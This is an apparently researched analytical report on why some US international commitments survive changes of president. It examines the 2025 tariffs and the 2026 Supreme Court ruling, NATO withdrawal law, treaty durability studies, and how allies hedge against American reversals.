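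Administrations of both parties have avoided WTO rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which could not hear cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. Trump's administration appealed in October 2020 after a WTO panel found that its tariffs on China broke WTO rules. Biden's did the same in January 2023, after panels ruled in December 2022 against steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump had introduced. The WTO normally authorises a trading partner to retaliate only after its case is complete, so blocking appointments also made authorised retaliation for later breaches less likely.

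### The tariffs of 2025

Each WTO member promises a maximum tariff for every product it has listed. US ceilings average between 3% and 4%. Each member must also charge all the others the same rate on a given product, unless a free trade agreement or another recognised exception applies.

In February 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China, in response to drug trafficking. In April he added tariffs of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country, with higher rates for dozens of them. The rate on most Chinese goods briefly reached 145%. The April tariffs also covered goods from Australia, Singapore and South Korea, although the United States had promised these countries duty-free trade in most goods. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the worldwide tariffs applied "notwithstanding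 any extant trade agreements". From March 2025, however, Trump exempted Canadian and Mexican goods that met the USMCA's conditions from the drug-related tariffs.

The administration could invoke the national security exceptions in these agreements. The United States has long maintained that each country judges its own security needs, but WTO panels rejected that argument in the steel cases. A tariff on Australia is also hard to justify on security grounds, since Australia buys more from the United States than it sells there.

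Trump imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 US law that presidents had used mainly for sanctions. It lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. No earlier president had used it to impose a tariff.

### The Supreme Court ruling and its limits

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing. He found no other federal law in which the word had that meaning. The government had argued that a president who may ban imports altogether must be allowed to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts replied that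 tariffs differ in kind from the other powers in the act because they raise revenue.

Small businesses and 12 US states had brought the cases. The ruling benefited foreign governments but did not enforce any promise made to them. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it barred private parties from suing over American breaches of them. The Court decided only that the law Trump had relied on did not give him this power, so he was free to look for another law that did.

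The same day, he imposed a 10% worldwide tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with a serious balance-of-payments deficit. His own lawyers had earlier told a court that the law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). A trade court ruled against this tariff too in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, and the tariff expired on 24 July. The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) explains the conditions each law sets.

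| Law | What the administration must show | Limit | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEPA (1977) | Emergency arising largely abroad | – | No tariffs allowed; importers can claim refunds |
| Section 122 (1974) | Serious balance-of-payments deficit | 15%, 150 days | Expired in July |
| Section 301 (1974) | Unfair foreign practices, after an investigation | Four years, renewable | 10–12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour; more proposed |
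| Section 232 (1962) | Imports that threaten national security | – | In force for products such as steel and cars |
| Section 338 (1930) | Discrimination against American commerce | 50% | 50% on some Canadian goods |

The ruling cost the government money for a while. Monthly tariff revenue fell from $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. But Brett Kavanaugh had predicted in his dissent that the decision "might not substantially constrain" future tariffs, and by the end of 2026 he looked largely right. On 25 November, three weeks after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the administration proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of building too many factories. Hearings begin on 25 January, so the tariffs are unlikely to start before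 February or March.

The new procedure requires an investigation, published findings and public comment. It may stop a president from raising a tariff rate from 34% to 125% within two days, as Trump did with China in April 2025, but it gives trading partners much less protection against a tariff being imposed at all.

### How binding the bilateral deals are

More than 20 trading partners responded to the 2025 tariffs by opening their markets or striking deals with Trump, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). The European Commission described its July 2025 deal as a political agreement that was not legally binding, while Malaysia and Cambodia signed formal agreements that October. Thailand had only a framework, and its negotiations with the US did not reach what the two governments called ["substantial conclusion"](#)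 until 17 November 2026.

Trump's tariff deals bind the United States only weakly, whatever their form. He negotiated them on his own authority and mostly offered smaller increases in tariffs that already exceeded US commitments at the WTO. After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, countries that had made concessions to get a lower rate faced, for a time, the same 10% tariff under Section 122 as countries that had conceded nothing.

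The November proposals would restore the difference, as figures from Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) and National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) show.

| Economy | Emergency tariff | Proposed tariff | Possible alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Japan | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| South Korea | 15% | 15% | 25% |
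| China | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| India | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Vietnam | 20% | 35% | 20% |

The first four could face the higher rate if Washington judges talks or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The last three could get a lower rate by making a deal or, in Singapore's case, by negotiating to Washington's satisfaction. In both situations the United States decides whether the partner has done enough, and the partner cannot appeal to a court. Singapore's position is the most unusual because it has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004 and would now have to negotiate to lower its rate to 10%.

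### The China tariffs as a test

A change of president does not always reverse trade policy. Biden kept the tariffs that Trump put on Chinese goods from 2018, although he had criticised them as a candidate and could have lifted them without Congress. In 2024 he raised some of them, taking the rate on electric cars from 25% to 100%. The 25% tariffs of 2018 on certain technological and industrial goods still apply, and the November proposal would add 20% on top.

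This is good evidence of a lasting change in both parties, and the TPP and the WTO appeals support the same conclusion. But tariffs can also survive because they are awkward to remove. Section 301 tariffs lapse after four years unless an industry that benefits asks to keep them, and hundreds of companies asked in 2022. Biden's treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, doubted that some of the tariffs served any strategic purpose, while his trade representative, Katherine Tai, wanted to keep them as leverage over China. The administration kept tariffs it might never have imposed, so its 2024 increases are better evidence of conviction than its decision to leave the old rates alone.

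The parties differ more over tariffs on allies than over tariffs on China. Biden let the European Union, Japan and Britain sell the United States set quantities of steel free of the 2018 tariffs, and Trump ended those arrangements in March 2025. Trump then imposed worldwide tariffs, and Biden never imposed anything like them. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from January, has promised to use "every tool at my disposal" against the worldwide tariffs, according to Scripps News' *US to hike tariffs on China, EU, Brazil and others*. Trump can veto any repeal, and some Democrats will probably support the tariffs on China.

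The evidence supports the view that both parties have changed on China and new trade agreements, but offers little support for it on tariffs on allies. A reversal by both parties is in one respect worse for a partner than a reversal by one, because the partner cannot wait for a friendlier party to take office. Vietnam joined the TPP talks expecting better access to the American market, and neither Biden nor Trump has offered it.

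The next test may come in 2029, when a new president takes office. Ryan Majerus, a trade official under both presidents, told News India Times that the administration probably hopes its new tariffs will outlast Trump. If they start in March 2027, their first four years will end in March 2031, more than two years into the next presidential term. A Democratic president could lift the tariffs on Europe and Japan well before then, but would have to give up the revenue and any concessions those governments had made to keep their rates at 15%.

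## Commitments that survived every change of president

Explaining why some commitments last requires examining those that every president has kept as well as those that were reversed. A commitment counts as kept here only if it is still in force, the United States still does what it promised, and presidents of both parties have upheld it. The second condition is needed because the United States often stays in agreements it has stopped honouring. Membership of the World Trade Organization fails this test because the United States has disabled the appeals system and exceeded the tariff ceilings it agreed to.

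### Six long-lived commitments

The Antarctic Treaty is the clearest example of a US commitment that has survived every change of president. Twelve countries signed it in 1959 and agreed to set aside their territorial disputes, keep military bases and nuclear tests off the continent, and let one another inspect their stations. It took effect in 1961, and the United States still runs three year-round stations there.

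The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crisis, and the World Bank, which lends for development, have lasted even longer. Congress approved American membership of both in July 1945. Neither is among the 66 bodies that Trump ordered agencies to leave in January 2026, and his treasury secretary has called for more American leadership in them. American funding for them has been less reliable. Congress took five years to approve a 2010 agreement that gave emerging economies a larger share in the IMF. In 2025 Trump proposed $3.2 billion for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, less than the $4 billion Biden had pledged.

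Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. The United States and four other nuclear powers promised not to help them get any, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. American presidents have broadly kept the promise not to spread the weapons, but many other members think they have neglected the disarmament negotiations. That complaint has grown stronger since New START expired without a successor.

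Jimmy Carter signed two treaties with Panama in 1977. One required the US to hand over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the handover, but he continued it as president, and Bill Clinton completed it. The other treaty guarantees the canal's neutrality and has no end date. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take the canal back, which was hard to reconcile with the neutrality treaty, but the canal remains Panamanian.

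The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also passes and gets a closer look below. NATO is the hardest to classify.

### NATO since 2025

The United States helped found NATO in 1949, and the Senate has approved every enlargement since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (2025). Under Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member must take only "such action as it deems necessary". Senators had asked for broad wording so that Congress could help decide how to respond. A president could therefore respond to an attack on Estonia without using force and still claim to have complied.

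Whether the promise still holds therefore depends largely on what the president would do, and Trump has sent conflicting signals. In April 2026 he said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance because it had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The Indian Express' *Trump called NATO a ‘paper tiger’, then signed Greenland pact* (2026) reports that in September he signed a pact that expands the American military presence in Greenland and ties the island's defence to NATO.

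On 2 December a reporter asked Trump whether he would defend NATO allies under Article 5. He answered that they "know what has to happen" and turned to their military spending, according to ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026). Three days earlier, according to the Polish president, Trump had affirmed the commitment by telephone.

American forces in Europe fell from about 90,000 in October 2024 to 78,000 in September 2026, according to El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin*. Allies had feared a further cut of up to 25,000 but now expect about 5,000, partly because the Pentagon saw during the Iran war how much it relies on European bases (The Straits Times, *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal*, 2026). Troop numbers may understate the change, because Washington also plans to withdraw a third of its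 F-15E and F-16 fighters and all eight of its refuelling aircraft, according to a press report cited by Miller, Edelman and Slocombe in *Europes crumbling defenses*.

NATO meets the legal part of the test. Its performance is in doubt, and probably only an attack would settle the matter.

### Nyarko's study of 7,966 agreements

A handful of famous agreements is too small a sample to show whether legal form matters. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* covers 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012, all taken from the State Department's annual list, *Treaties in Force*. About 5% were Article II treaties, and the rest were executive agreements, most of which probably rested on a statute. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended if it was on the list one year and missing the next.

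Only a fifth of the agreements ended during the study, so nobody knew how long the other four fifths would last. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Nyarko borrowed their method, which estimates the hazard, meaning the chance that an agreement still in force ends in a given year:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard for a baseline agreement of age *t*, *x* stands for features such as legal form, subject and partner country, and *β* measures how much each feature raises or lowers the hazard. An agreement still in force counts as evidence only for the years it has lasted.

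In every version of the model, making an agreement as a treaty lowered its risk of ending. Among agreements made when the president had weak support in the Senate, the treaty coefficient was −1.315, which means that a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27% of that of a comparable executive agreement (e^(−1.315) ≈ 0.27). Nyarko estimates that a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012, compared with 15% for a comparable treaty.

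The State Department's list does not separate sole executive agreements from those that Congress authorised. To check whether the sole ones were causing the result, Nyarko dropped the shortest-lived 10% of agreements, treating them all as sole executive agreements, and the gap remained. Another weakness is that the "typical" agreement here is a defence agreement with Mexico under Reagan. Only about 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the 15% figure relies heavily on how treaties fared in other fields.

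Nyarko's explanation is that treaties are costly signals, because a president who works for 67 Senate votes shows partners that the promise is serious. If so, the treaty form should matter most when votes are hardest to get. It did matter slightly more then, when a treaty's risk was 27% of an executive agreement's, compared with 31% when votes were easier to get. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

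### What duration measures

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements were food sales meant to last a few years. The United States and Taiwan made four of them between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would record such a series as repeated failures, even though the cooperation continued. In a random sample that includes 76 American agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date, which could account for much of the gap in durability between them.

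She also argues that a commitment's long duration is poor evidence that it is serious. The United States accepted export quotas in a series of fixed-term coffee agreements, even though these went against its usual free-market principles. It has also joined human rights treaties that have no end date but required it to change very little.

Swaine (2019) points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the partner may have left, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. The list also includes what Swaine calls "zombie pacts", which are still in force but no longer matter.

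Legal forms are also not assigned at random. If presidents save the treaty for agreements they expect to last, treaties will last longer even if the form has no effect. Sometimes the president does not choose the form. Swaine notes that the Senate, not Moscow, insisted on a treaty for the SALT II arms agreement of 1979. A treaty that senators forced on a president is weak evidence of how committed the president was.

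Nyarko controlled for subject, partner and president, which rules out some rival explanations but not these. Treaties last longer on average, but that does not mean a president could double an agreement's duration by sending it to the Senate.

### What the exits since 2017 add

Nyarko's data end before the recent withdrawals. The INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the UN climate convention all date from the years he studied and were still in force in 2012, so they count among the agreements that survived in his data. Trump has since withdrawn the United States from the INF and Open Skies treaties and given notice of withdrawal from the climate convention.

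Three exits from about 400 treaties barely change the average, but the average may be a poor guide to the risk for contested treaties. In Nyarko's data, 94% of extradition agreements are treaties, and presidential candidates do not campaign against extradition. The recent exits show that the Senate's consent protects a treaty much less once one party opposes it. A partner with a contested promise should not assume that its risk over thirty years is only 15%.

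### The Montreal Protocol and the Kigali amendment

Climate policy has changed with almost every recent president, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits greenhouse gases, has survived them all. It began as a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Reagan's administration signed it, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

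Several things helped the Montreal Protocol survive changes of president. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and was working on substitutes. The protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out, so American firms would lose export markets if the United States left. In 1990 Congress wrote the phase-out into the Clean Air Act. Later presidents carried out the phase-out, although George W. Bush's administration sought large exemptions for a farm pesticide under the protocol's own procedure.

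Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In October 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the protocol to cut HFCs by 80–85% by 2047. Trump won the presidency less than a month later and never sent the amendment to the Senate. In 2017 an appeals court ruled, in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, that the 1990 law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies replace HFCs. The United States seemed likely to abandon the Kigali amendment, as it did the Paris Agreement.

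American manufacturers rescued the Kigali amendment's cuts to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). They had invested in the next generation of coolants and wanted one national timetable instead of a different rule in each state. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act as part of a spending bill, and Trump signed it. The act requires an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036, the same as the amendment. Its cuts took effect in January 2022, and the Senate approved the amendment itself that September by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

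The statute does not protect every HFC rule. In autumn 2025 the EPA proposed to relax its rules for some equipment, including supermarket refrigerators. But the statute sets the overall schedule, and only Congress can change that schedule.

### Five explanations

The Montreal Protocol has everything that might make a commitment last: the Senate's consent, a statute, domestic groups that benefit, reciprocal gains and little public attention. Its survival therefore does not show which of these matters. Commitments that lack one of them, or that failed despite having it, are more informative.

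Nyarko found that commitments last longer on average when the Senate consents to them as treaties. But the IMF and the World Bank have lasted since 1945 without an Article II vote, though the Senate approved them by 61 votes to 16, well over the two thirds a treaty needs. Trump is withdrawing from the climate convention, although no senator voted against it. Broad support may make commitments last, whatever the procedure, but that support can fade after the vote.

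The AIM Act is a good argument for implementing statutes, but PEPFAR's statute did not prevent deep cuts to the programme. The difference is probably who has to act. The AIM Act limits what companies may produce and import, and a company can sue if the EPA ignores the law. PEPFAR depends on officials to sign contracts and pay clinics abroad, and a president can stop them long before a court intervenes.

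Domestic chemical companies that benefited from the Kigali amendment saved it. Support from large exporters was not enough to save the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which trade unions opposed. The chemical companies faced no opponent as well organised as the unions. The Antarctic Treaty has outlasted most other commitments, although it has hardly any domestic constituency beyond a few thousand scientists and support workers.

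Reciprocal gains explain well why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived, since an American exit would give other countries an excuse to build nuclear weapons. They also help to explain why Trump left the World Health Organization but stayed in the IMF, although Congress had approved both memberships by statute. The United States has about 16% of the votes at the IMF, where major decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. At the WHO it has one vote, like every other member. But reciprocal gains protect a commitment only if the president believes the United States benefits, and Trump did not believe it benefited from duty-free trade with Australia.

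Few voters have heard of the Kigali amendment, which made it easier for Republican senators to support. But famous commitments have also survived, including NATO and the Panama treaties, and obscure ones have not always done so. The 66 bodies on Trump's withdrawal list included study groups on cotton, lead and zinc. Obscurity keeps a commitment out of election campaigns but does not protect it when an administration reviews everything the country belongs to.

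A commitment is most convincing when a statute binds private companies and some companies would lose if Congress repealed it. However, most of the evidence for this comes from one protocol, and many promises between governments give no company a stake.

### The law against leaving NATO

In 2023 Congress tried to protect US membership in NATO by forbidding the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The statute also bans spending on an unauthorised exit and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. Its sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and now Trump's secretary of state, according to *Congress approves bill barring presidents from unilaterally exiting NATO*, published by Kaine's office. The Congressional Research Service, in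 *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), describes it as apparently the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally leaving a treaty.

No court has ruled on the law restricting withdrawal from NATO, because no president has defied it. In 2020, the Justice Department argued over the Open Skies Treaty that the president alone has the power to leave treaties, so Congress cannot restrict it. Under that reasoning, the NATO law would be unconstitutional.

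A court would probably start from a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, under which a president who acts against a statute can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. The president's lawyers could cite the recognition of foreign governments, which the Supreme Court treats as an exclusive power although the Constitution does not mention it. Their opponents could reply that the Constitution gives the Senate a role in making treaties, that Congress and presidents often ended treaties together in the nineteenth century, and that no administration seems to have claimed an exclusive power to end them before 2020. The opponents have the better argument, but no precedent settles the matter.

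The greater difficulty may be finding someone who can sue. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges can decide whether a statute intrudes on the president's foreign policy powers, which makes a dismissal like Goldwater's less likely. But a plaintiff must still show a personal injury. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* summarises a July 2026 meeting at which lawyers and congressional staff looked for candidates:

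- Americans who work directly for NATO, perhaps fewer than 100 people, could lose their jobs.
- The state of Virginia might sue because a university and the city of Norfolk appear to have contracts with a NATO command there.
- Defence companies would have a clear injury but little wish to sue the government that buys most of their products.
- The House or the Senate could sue as a body if its members voted to authorise it.

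An early version of the law provided for such a vote, but negotiators dropped that part to save the rest. Lawfare notes that either chamber could still authorise a suit on its own. From January 2027, Democrats will be able to do so in both chambers. They would have to act fairly quickly, because an exit takes effect a year after notice.

Even if the courts fully blocked a formal exit, a president could still weaken the alliance. The treaty does not require American troops in Europe, so a president can bring them home. A president can also leave senior posts empty, block joint decisions or refuse to say how the United States would respond to an attack. Participants at the Brookings meeting reported that European governments worry more about such steps than about a formal exit, and that some are already planning for a defence with less American help.

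Congress has passed a separate law on troop numbers, but it mostly delays cuts. The Pentagon may not keep forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days unless it has assessed the risks, consulted allies and waited 60 days. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) adds that the limit applies only to funds for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September.

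Two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a NATO Shield Act in September 2026. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, reports that the bill would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it. That would reinforce the ban on leaving NATO but do little about a president who keeps the US in the alliance while doing less for it.

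### The commitments compared

The last two rows of the table are commitments that were reversed, included because a feature found in both surviving and reversed commitments cannot explain why some survived. The entries on attention and beneficiaries are rough judgements.

| Commitment | Senate consent | Implementing statute | Domestic beneficiaries | Reciprocal gains | Low public attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
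| NATO | 82–13 | Yes, and a ban on leaving alone | Arms makers | Yes, but Trump disputes the balance | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 83–15 | Yes, on nuclear exports | Few | Strong | Mostly |
| IMF and World Bank | No; ordinary majorities in both chambers | Yes | Banks, exporters | Yes, with a US veto on major IMF decisions | Mostly |
| Antarctic Treaty | 66–21 | Yes, on conservation | Scientists | Yes | Yes |
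| Montreal Protocol and Kigali amendment | 83–0; 69–27 | Yes, binding on companies | Chemical and cooling firms | Yes, backed by trade limits | Yes |
| Panama Canal neutrality treaty | 68–32 | Yes, mainly for the handover | Shippers, exporters | Yes | No |
| UN climate convention (exit due February 2027) | 92–0 | None of its own | Some clean energy firms | Yes, but slow and uneven | No |
| WHO (exit announced, validity disputed) | No; joint resolution | Yes | Few | Yes, in disease data | Only until 2020 |

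## How foreign governments judge and insure against US reversals

Foreign governments can decide how much to trust the next American promise and prepare for it to fail, but they have little say in whether Congress protects an agreement. Most research on this trust relies on surveys of ordinary citizens, who may react quite differently from the ministries that sign agreements.

### Foreign publics and American divisions

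*Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) reports an experiment on 6,009 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain. In August 2024, each person read a short description of an imaginary US government in 2028. The researchers randomly varied four features: which party held the presidency and Congress, whether the president was moderate or "very partisan", whether one party controlled both branches, and whether the American public was highly polarised. The table shows how each feature changed the answers, in percentage points.

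| Feature of US politics | Favourable view of the government | Belief that its nuclear protection is reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly polarised public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic instead of Republican Congress | +4.1 | No significant effect |
| Democratic instead of Republican president | No significant effect | No significant effect |

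A polarised public did the most damage on both measures, whichever party governed. But the effects in the right-hand column are much smaller than those in the left. Many people who disliked the imaginary government still thought it would protect their country.

The results also imply that a friendlier Congress can make the United States less popular. If Democrats win Congress under a Republican president, as they did in November 2026, the government gains 4.1 points for the change of party but loses 8.7 for being divided, leaving it 4.6 points less popular than a fully Republican one.

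These results call for caution. The sample includes Americans, and because everyone answered in English, the Indian and Israeli respondents were probably not typical of their countries. Respondents were also told outright that the public was polarised, which people abroad might never notice themselves. A smaller repeat in June 2025, under a different president, gave broadly similar results among 1,590 Americans and Britons.

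Respondents cared little about which party held the White House and a great deal about the electorate, which stays the same when a president leaves. These findings do not fit well with the theory that partners punish the leader who broke a promise and give the next one a fresh start.

*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports a similar experiment on 2,008 British adults in October 2018. Some read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, others that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. Reading about policy disagreement made people 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable future partner. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect. Even in the control group, most people thought the United States no longer kept its commitments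 to foreign countries, but expected it to help if Britain were in danger.

Myrick concludes that polarisation harms future partnerships more than existing commitments, but her data support this only weakly. Reading about policy disagreement lowered support for future agreements by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale and belief in American military help by 0.13, each with a margin of error of about 0.17. Only the drop in support for agreements is statistically significant, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. With a sample three times as large, Webley-Brown and Sukin found a small loss of faith in an existing guarantee.

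### American voters and South Korea

Allies also have reason to watch American voters, because a president who expects no punishment at home can break a promise more easily. Bäcker-Peral and Park (2024), in *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization*, tested how firmly voters support the alliance with South Korea. In March 2023 they asked 625 Americans about four imaginary conflicts, including a North Korean invasion of a South Korean island. On a scale from −5 to 5, Republicans were about one point less willing to help than Democrats, though on average they still favoured helping in three of the four conflicts.

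In an earlier survey of 1,896 people, a made-up promise to defend South Korea raised Republican support by more than a point when it came from Donald Trump instead of a neutral expert, and lowered Democratic support by about a third of a point. Invented social media posts complaining that South Korea relied too much on American help cut Republican support for sending troops by about a point, and the phrase "ripping us off" cut it by another half point. Posts about duty and American values had no measurable effect on either party.

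A president could probably turn many Republican voters against the alliance, though Trump could also persuade them to support it. The surveys measured opinions minutes after people read a single message, so they can't show whether the change would last until an actual crisis.

### What governments do after a withdrawal

Governments may keep signing agreements with a country their citizens distrust. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, therefore looks at treaty records instead of opinions. The study covers 222 occasions between 1945 and 2010 when a country became the first to leave a multilateral treaty that others stayed in. It counts how many treaties other countries then ratified that the leaver had already joined, and compares members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it:

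effect = (members after − members before) − (outsiders after − outsiders before)

After a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it over the next seven years. Schmidt calculates that for a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour.

Governments seem to react mainly to promises broken to them. After a country left a treaty, the other members cooperated with it less, but outsiders did not pull back. Since every withdrawal is public, outsiders should have reacted too if leaving gave a country a general reputation for unreliability. This drop in cooperation was larger after prominent exits, and exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

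A fall of 8% is a modest penalty, but the United States may face a larger one, because the data stop before Trump's withdrawals and exclude bilateral agreements such as the ABM Treaty. They also exclude cases in which a country breaks a treaty without leaving it, as the United States did with its tariffs in 2025.

International agreements usually survive an American exit. Arias, a political scientist at Lehigh University, finds that public support for them largely holds up around the world when the United States leaves. Schmidt finds that withdrawal makes agreements elsewhere harder to reach but pushes a treaty's remaining members to reform it. Eleven countries did this when they rewrote the Trans-Pacific Partnership without the United States.

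### Hedging and leaving

A partner hedges by taking steps to limit its losses if the United States reverses a commitment. It still wants the commitment and stays in the alliance, whereas leaving would end both its dependence on American protection and the protection itself.

France pulled out of NATO's military command in 1966 and sent allied troops home but remained a member. Schmidt's case study shows that the other members expected this but still reacted angrily and looked for ways to punish France. A hedge that breaks promises to allies can therefore lose as much goodwill as a reversal. Most of the hedging around the 2024 election, which journalists and officials called "Trump-proofing", was less drastic.

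### Moving aid for Ukraine to NATO

From 2022, American officers ran most of the system that matched Ukraine's requests with other countries' weapons. Jens Stoltenberg, then head of NATO, had been urging the alliance to take over. According to Krasnoshtan (2026), in *Strategic Shift in NATO's Support for Ukraine*, the members finally agreed because the American election was approaching. They created the NATO Security Assistance and Training for Ukraine (NSATU) command in July 2024, and it began work that December, a month before Trump's inauguration. NATO Allied Command Transformation says instead that donors' efforts had become fragmented, though the two explanations are compatible.

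The allies wanted deliveries and training for Ukraine to continue if Washington stopped organising them, and their plan worked. NATO Security Assistance and Training for Ukraine (NSATU) now coordinates more than 80% of military aid to the country. The main supply hub, in Poland, handles about 18,000 tons of equipment each month. A German Patriot unit took over its air defence in January 2025, and by June NATO and European countries had taken on most of the hub's work.

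Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it in March 2025, and held back Patriot interceptors in July. NATO Security Assistance and Training for Ukraine (NSATU) could not prevent this, because it can coordinate only the aid that members are willing to send.

NATO Security Assistance and Training for Ukraine (NSATU) is a form of Trump-proofing, yet an American general commands it from a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany. He took over from another American in August 2026, and NATO (2026) expects a European or Canadian officer to replace him in about a year. NATO decides by consensus, so a US president could recall the American officers but could not close the command alone.

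### Paying Ukraine in advance

In June 2024 the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, promised Ukraine about $50 billion in loans before the end of the year. Ukraine does not repay them from its own budget:

1. Western countries have frozen Russian central bank reserves, including about €210 billion held mostly in the EU, according to Kyiv Post's *EU Sends $6.8 Billion to Ukraine*.
2. The reserves earn interest, which Russia cannot collect.
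3. The G7 lends Ukraine money now.
4. The future interest repays the loans.

The US Treasury paid its whole $20 billion share of the G7 loan to Ukraine into a World Bank fund on 10 December 2024 (Reuters, *US disburses $20b to Ukraine as part of G7 loan*, 2024). No payment was left for Trump to cancel when he took office six weeks later.

This hedge best achieved what its designers intended. The scheme, including the American money, paid Ukraine another $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Ukraine Financial Support Tracker* (Klimchuk, Krukovets and colleagues, 2026). The EU has paid its full €18.1 billion, and Britain made its last payment in April 2026.

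Joe Biden left $3.8 billion of unused authority to send Ukraine weapons from American stocks. Krasnoshtan writes that the new administration had no intention of using it. Ukraine kept receiving the money Biden had already paid out, but the weapons authority was useless without a president willing to use it.

Advance payment has limits, because the American share will run out and Trump has no duty to replace it. Repayment also depends on Europe keeping the reserves frozen. Until December 2025 the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so any member government could have ended it. The EU then made the freeze indefinite, though a peace settlement could still return the reserves to Russia.

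### Trade appeals without the United States

After the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, the EU, China, Canada and others built a substitute that does not require American consent. Their Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in April 2020, uses an existing WTO rule that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration. Members agree in advance to use this arbitration for appeals. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each case, and both sides must accept the result.

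The arrangement predated the 2024 election, and its members needed it to work whoever won, since presidents of both parties had blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Britain and Malaysia joined in 2025, after Trump's return, and by the middle of that year it covered more than 50 WTO members, counting each EU country. Under its terms, it remains in use because the Appellate Body still has no judges. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) uses alternative leaders and authoritative institutions to explain why some bodies survive an American withdrawal. The arrangement had both, since the EU organised it and WTO law made its rulings binding.

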